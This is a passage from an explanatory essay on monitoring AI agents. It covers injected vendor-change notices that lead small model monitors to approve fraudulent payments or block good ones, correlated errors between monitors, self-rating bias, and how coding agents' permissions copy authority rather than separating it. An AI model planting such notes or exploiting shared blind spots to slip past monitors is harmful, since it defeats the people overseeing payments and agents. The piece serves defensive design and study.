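This difference is smaller than it looks, because well-formed messages can mislead programs too. Both user names in the 2015 OpenSSH flaw were valid, and the trusted side needed its own reliable record to compare them with. The same remedy works for an AI system when someone has recorded the relevant facts.

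In Zanolini's payment example, the user names a vendor and the agent proposes a payment. Each monitor compares the payee, account, amount and reference with one of three records: the emailed invoice, the company's vendor record or the vendor's online portal. When an attacker planted a notice of a change to the vendor's account in one of these records, the small language models reading that record approved between 1% and 48% of the frauds, depending on the model. Such a notice has no effect on a rule engine, which is ordinary software that compares the fields, so an attacker has to falsify the fields themselves to mislead it.

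On the other hand, a language model can detect irregularities that no rule covers. Zanolini discovered this by accident when a model refused to write an attack note and its refusal ended up in the invoice email. Opus treated the odd text as a sign of tampering and blocked 11 of 40 correct payments. In a controlled repeat, Opus blocked 30% of correct payments with the refusal present and none with a neutral line in its place. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 blocked none in either case. These were false alarms, but a company would probably want to know if someone had interfered with an invoice, and a rule engine that compares four fields would never report it.

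Many questions that require an AI monitor can't be answered by checking a record. For example, whether "clean up old branches" covers the copies on a shared server depends on what the user meant. Zanolini calls such questions judgements, on which two correct monitors may disagree. Zanolini measured only factual checks.

### What would make a model small enough to verify?

OpenSSH's monitor process is small enough to audit, and seL4 is small enough to prove correct. The small models in Zanolini's study have roughly four to nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Nobody can audit these the way they would audit code, so Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor needs another interpretation.

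One interpretation of the comparison is that everything except the model should be verified. The proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* cover the plan and the monitor but not the model, so the model can be any size. Provos and colleagues treated the child process the same way. This is the soundest interpretation, but it applies only to a model in an untrusted position.

A trusted model could instead be small in what it can do. An AI monitor that can only approve or block has two possible outputs, and a designer can work out the consequences of each. If ordinary software has already refused everything outside the user's permissions, the worst the monitor can do is block every remaining call or approve them all. This limits the harm from a bad monitor but doesn't improve its decisions.

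Tests can only roughly measure how often a monitor's verdicts are wrong. If a monitor makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is probably below about 3/n, so demonstrating a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without an error. Even then, the result would hold only for cases like those tested, and attackers look for other cases.

Asking the model about its own weaknesses doesn't solve this. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if two situations look identical to a model when it sees them separately, it must give the same report for both, so the report can't reveal that they differ. A monitor that can't tell a certain forged invoice from a genuine one will report equal confidence in each. Information about this blind spot has to come from an observer that can tell the two apart.

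Smaller models are also not reliably safer, though smaller programs usually are. In Zanolini's tests, the smallest model, Gemma 4 E4B, was the best of the four small models at ignoring notes that told it to block correct payments. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as badly as the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5.

### Do two models make the same mistakes?

If no single model is reliable enough, a designer can add a second, but this helps only as far as the two fail on different cases. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share p of bad actions, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

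p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each monitor misses p = 10% of bad actions and their misses are independent, 1% of bad actions get past both. If the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.5, that rises to 5.5%, so the second monitor catches less than half of what the first one misses.

OpenSSH had a similar problem on a small scale, because its two processes shared buffer code and one bug there could have compromised both. Language models from different companies have no identifiable shared code of this kind, yet they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

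Buying the monitor from a different company helps less than one might expect. On the first leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement rising by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, but it is still a problem if the plausible wrong answer is to approve a bad action.

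Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They too found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. They also had nine models judge answers without seeing the correct ones, and every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

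Errors made by different language models can be very highly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

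Evidence that judges favour their own model family is mixed. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested models that judge the psychological safety of chatbots. A Gemini judge gave its own family's answers an average score of 4.14, while the GPT-5 and Claude judges gave the same answers 3.16. But across all answers, the Gemini judge's scores were about 0.7 higher than the average of the other two, so general leniency may explain most of the gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found no advantage to sharing a family in a narrower test, where a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the text scored 0.605 and one from another family scored 0.615.

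### The same model in a fresh prompt

A separate prompt can help even when both prompts go to the same model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own actions, either in the same conversation or in a fresh prompt. For software fixes, they measured how well the ratings separated working code from failing code, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

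| Where the model rates its code | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh prompt | 0.99 |
| Later in the same conversation | 0.92 |
| In the same reply | 0.89 |

In one setting, rating its own work in this way made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection. Where the code appeared in the conversation mattered much more than telling the model that it had written the code, which had little effect. Giving the models longer to reason didn't consistently help.

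This supports the comparison with OpenSSH, where the monitor and child processes ran the same program for two decades and still gained from being separate. The bias was weak or absent when models rated code that someone else had written, so developers who test an AI monitor on a fixed set of examples can overestimate how well an agent monitors itself.

### Monitors that read the same evidence

Zanolini's main experiment compared the effects of sharing a model and sharing evidence. It ran four small models on each of the three payment records, which made twelve monitors. Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved worked through a single record and affected only the monitors that read it. The rate at which two monitors failed together correlated at 0.70 with whether they shared a record, and almost not at all with whether they shared a model family. Adding more models, even excellent ones,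 therefore provides little extra protection if they all read the same forged invoice.

Attacks that blocked correct payments spread differently, misleading monitors from several families and across all three records. The notes were in the agent's written justification for the payment, which all twelve monitors read. When Zanolini hid the justification, these errors fell almost to their normal level.

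The result suggests counting records instead of votes. At the same level of safety, a rule requiring approval from readers of at least two different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule based on counting or weighting votes blocked 7.4%.

There is a general condition for when any rule can work. Let M be the set of all monitors, A any set that an attacker can get to approve a bad payment, and R any set that an attacker can get to block a good one. A rule that stops every bad payment and allows every good one can exist only if

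A ∪ R ≠ M for every such A and R

Suppose one attack can make a set of monitors R reject good payments, and another can make a set A approve bad ones. If A and R together include every monitor, the monitors that still approve a good payment after the first attack could all approve a bad payment after the second, and no rule based on the monitors' decisions can distinguish the two cases. The twelve monitors had this problem. One attack left only two of them approving correct payments, and both read the invoice. Adding a rule engine that read the vendor record fixed this for all the attacks Zanolini measured.

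These payments were invented and had three complete records, while few of an agent's decisions have even two. Still, they suggest that a designer should consider what each monitor can read before considering which company trained it.

### Separating authority or copying it

Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. A bank that gives a second clerk the power to make payments copies authority, because either clerk can now pay alone. It would separate authority by requiring one clerk to request a payment and another to approve it.

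Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, applied this distinction to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file, and worked out the smallest group of participants that could bring about each one. The participants included the agent, the user and any AI reviewer.

| Configuration | Outcomes one participant can bring about alone | Outcomes that need two or more |
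|---|---|---|
| Codex, with approval by the user or an AI reviewer | 318 | 279 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 |
| OpenCode, building or planning mode | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, fewest confirmations | 545 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI, the same with an AI reviewer | 11 | 541 |

Full access let Codex bring about only two new outcomes, but it also let Codex bring about 279 outcomes alone that had previously required a second participant. Codex can also start more agents with the same permissions, and each can bring about the same outcomes alone, so adding agents creates more ways to do harm without adding a check. In OpenCode, even a helper agent meant for exploring code could do everything the main agent could.

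A mode's name can also be misleading. OpenCode's planning mode blocks the usual tool for editing files but leaves the command line, which can make the same changes. Gemini's planning mode also removes the command line, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked applies here unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also found that Codex and OpenCode failed to recognise some commands that should have gone to review. In Codex, a sandbox still protected files outside the workspace. OpenCode had no sandbox, so the agent could delete those files without the user's approval. OpenSSH also sandboxes its child process to limit the damage if other protections fail.

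AuthorityLens counts a reviewer as a separate participant no matter how careless it is or how closely it resembles the agent. If both run the same model and read the same forged document, the count is still two, even though that document may mislead both.

### When the planner itself is at fault

Most defences against prompt injection assume an honest planner. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* makes this assumption explicit and leaves the planner's correctness out of scope. A plan that sends the user's calendar to the wrong person meets the paper's standard, because the reference agent follows the same plan.

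The designs differ in how much they still help if the planner misunderstands its user or pursues a goal of its own.

| Design | Protection against a faulty planner |
|---|---|
| Dual-LLM pattern | None, because the planner controls the tools |
| Labels on data, as in CaMeL and FIDES | Limits on who may receive private data still apply, but the planner's own choices count as trusted |
| Separate rules for each task, as in Trident | The monitor refuses calls outside the administrator's rules, and asks the user about others that the task's rules don't cover |
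| Fixed permissions and sandboxes, as in L3M | The planner can do only what its permissions allow |
| Monitors with independent records, as in Zanolini's study | They can block a payment that doesn't match the request or the records |

Bernstein's objection to relying on least privilege applies to the first row, because a planner that controls the mailbox is trusted code even if it never reads a stranger's email. Trident is stronger because ordinary software enforces its rules, but a model writes the rules for each task. If that model and the planner misread the user's request in the same way, the rules will permit the mistake.

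Zanolini's monitors are designed on the assumption that the agent may be compromised but the user's request is legitimate. They would therefore let through a payment that matched every record, even if nobody should have ordered it.

The checks in ordinary software would not reliably stop a planner from cancelling the wrong meetings, because cancelling meetings is part of its job. An AI monitor might notice the mistake if it understood the request better than the planner did. Public evidence about how well such monitoring works still depends heavily on AI companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.
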